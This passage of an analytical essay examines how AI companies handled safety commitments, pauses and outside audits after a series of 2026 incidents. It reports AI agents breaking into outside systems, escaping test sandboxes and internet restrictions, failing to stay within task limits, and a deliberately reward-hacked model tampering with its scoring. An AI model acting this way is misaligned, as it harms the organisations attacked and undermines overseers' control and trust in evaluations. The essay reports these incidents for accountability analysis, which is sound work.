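| OpenAI | 8 May, a failed attempt to break into an internal system | Partly in late May; its link to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July | A team noticed agents on the internet; in July, an alert about its own systems and a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face |
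| Anthropic | January | July and August | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving its systems |

Anthropic was the slowest to notice its incidents. They involved single agents and were harder to detect than an attack by 700 agents, but Anthropic presents safety as its purpose and had not been reading enough of its own test records.

### The pledge to pause

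In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

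Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This is the inevitability defence again, applied to a promise Anthropic made when it already had competitors.

Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Another objection is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back. A company with a long lead gives up little by stopping for a month, but one with a rival three weeks behind would lose its lead. The new condition therefore excuses Anthropic from pausing when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

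The exception may also excuse the company most of the time. OpenAI came close to matching Claude Mythos Preview in about three weeks, and a lead that short would hardly count as significant. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If each company may relax its rules because of what the others do, the least careful company can give all the others grounds to relax theirs.

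Anthropic's reasoning for removing the promise has some merit, because leaving it in place when the company's leaders no longer meant to keep it would have misled people who relied on it. But Anthropic had used the promise as evidence that it differed from its rivals, and it can no longer claim that difference.

The replacement depends on how honestly and accurately Anthropic assesses itself. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* compared the August report with confidential evidence. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also judged that the public report understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating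 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic promised its own account of where it stood.

### The pauses that did happen

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work in 2026, mostly after the accidents. The entries for Anthropic come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The August entries for OpenAI come from the company's own account and from Nolan (2026), a Fortune reporter. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's decisions in September.

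| 2026 | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | All changes to the environments in which it trains models by trial and error | About a month |
| From late July | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Until it had added controls, which took less time for internal tests |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
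| August | OpenAI | Trial-and-error training of new models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Still on hold on 26 August |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools | Until it was confident of further safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It shelved the release |

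OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, in which an agent got past internet restrictions during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The company reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. Giving up a finished product is a greater sacrifice than stopping a test, and it is the best evidence here that safety concerns could override a sale. But by November OpenAI was publishing test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

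Anthropic's April freeze is useful evidence because it came before any public embarrassment. The company had found that it was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and that some of them rewarded cheating. During the freeze it identified problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. In February it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training for a similar reason. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

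These measures cost money but did little to slow the companies' overall progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a week after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic could therefore pause its riskiest training for weeks and still speed up over the year.

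### How money and competition press on a mandate

A company that sells AI models relies on revenue and investment to pay for the chips that train the next ones, and its investors expect more revenue later. If it withholds its best model, customers can move to a rival that has something similar. Its staff often own shares, so a delay may reduce their wealth too. These pressures can affect decisions even if everyone at the company still believes in safety. Each exception to a safety commitment can look reasonable because the alternative seems to be handing the lead to somebody worse.

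Listing on the stock market may increase the pressure. Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026, in what KSL said could be the largest such offering ever. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, but the law leaves them a lot of freedom in balancing the two.

Some employees describe the conflict openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the same article, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said no laboratory had solved the problem well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Their candour suggests that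 the safety culture is real, but it also shows that such a culture can coexist with continued building at a level of risk its own members consider extreme.

An institution's political conduct is also evidence of its commitment to its safety mandate. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI answered that it was developing safeguards that governments did not yet require. Both statements could be true, since a company may prefer precautions that it can later change.

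### The terms of outside checks

Both companies let METR examine them in 2026, which few firms in any industry would do during a crisis, but each company set the terms. At OpenAI, three investigators spent six days on site. The investigation did not cover the company's response or the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report. METR refused payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had made some editorial decisions with a view to not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

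Outside reviewers of Anthropic had different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing from the review. For the four hacking incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gave METR wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks.

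METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the deepest review, yet it made the least evidence public. The investigators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as saying that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also called the material commercially sensitive.

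Here, preventing proliferation conflicts with holding the institution to its purpose. McCandlish may well be right that the details would help competitors, but the same redactions protect the company from scrutiny and preserve its advantage. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could see the evidence without publishing it, as nuclear inspectors do. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data. A legal right to that access would also remove investigators' worry about offending the company hosting them.

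### Whether a safety mandate changed conduct

Companies with weaker safety mandates had accidents too. Axios reported that Meta, whose AI laboratory did not begin as a safety project, also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of an AISI test environment but did not try to break into other organisations' websites. On the public record, the two companies with the strongest founding commitments to safety had the most serious incidents.

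That comparison is unfair to them. They had more capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong. They also searched for incidents and published what they found. A company that never examines its test records will have nothing to report, so the number of known accidents partly depends on how hard each company looked.

AISI's exercise allows a closer comparison because the same body tested both companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), which leaves 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). If Anthropic's safety mandate had made its models behave better, we would expect the opposite. However, the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind. The result also comes from one exercise and one model from each company, so it is only weak evidence about the companies in general.

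An experiment by Anthropic offers some support for its precautions. Its researchers trained a model in 80 environments that they knew allowed cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its scoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Removing bad environments therefore seems to make a model safer, although Anthropic ran the test itself. Any competent developer would have reason to remove them, since a model that cheats is also a worse product.

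The mandate's effect is clearer in what the two companies disclosed and how they spent staff time than in whether they avoided accidents. But fear of regulators and customers may also explain some of this behaviour. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before the company published its full report. To separate these motives, outside investigators would have to apply the same definition of an incident to the test records of several companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. They would also need to know how many tests each company ran, what it did after the first warning, and whether it slowed down when no outsider was watching.
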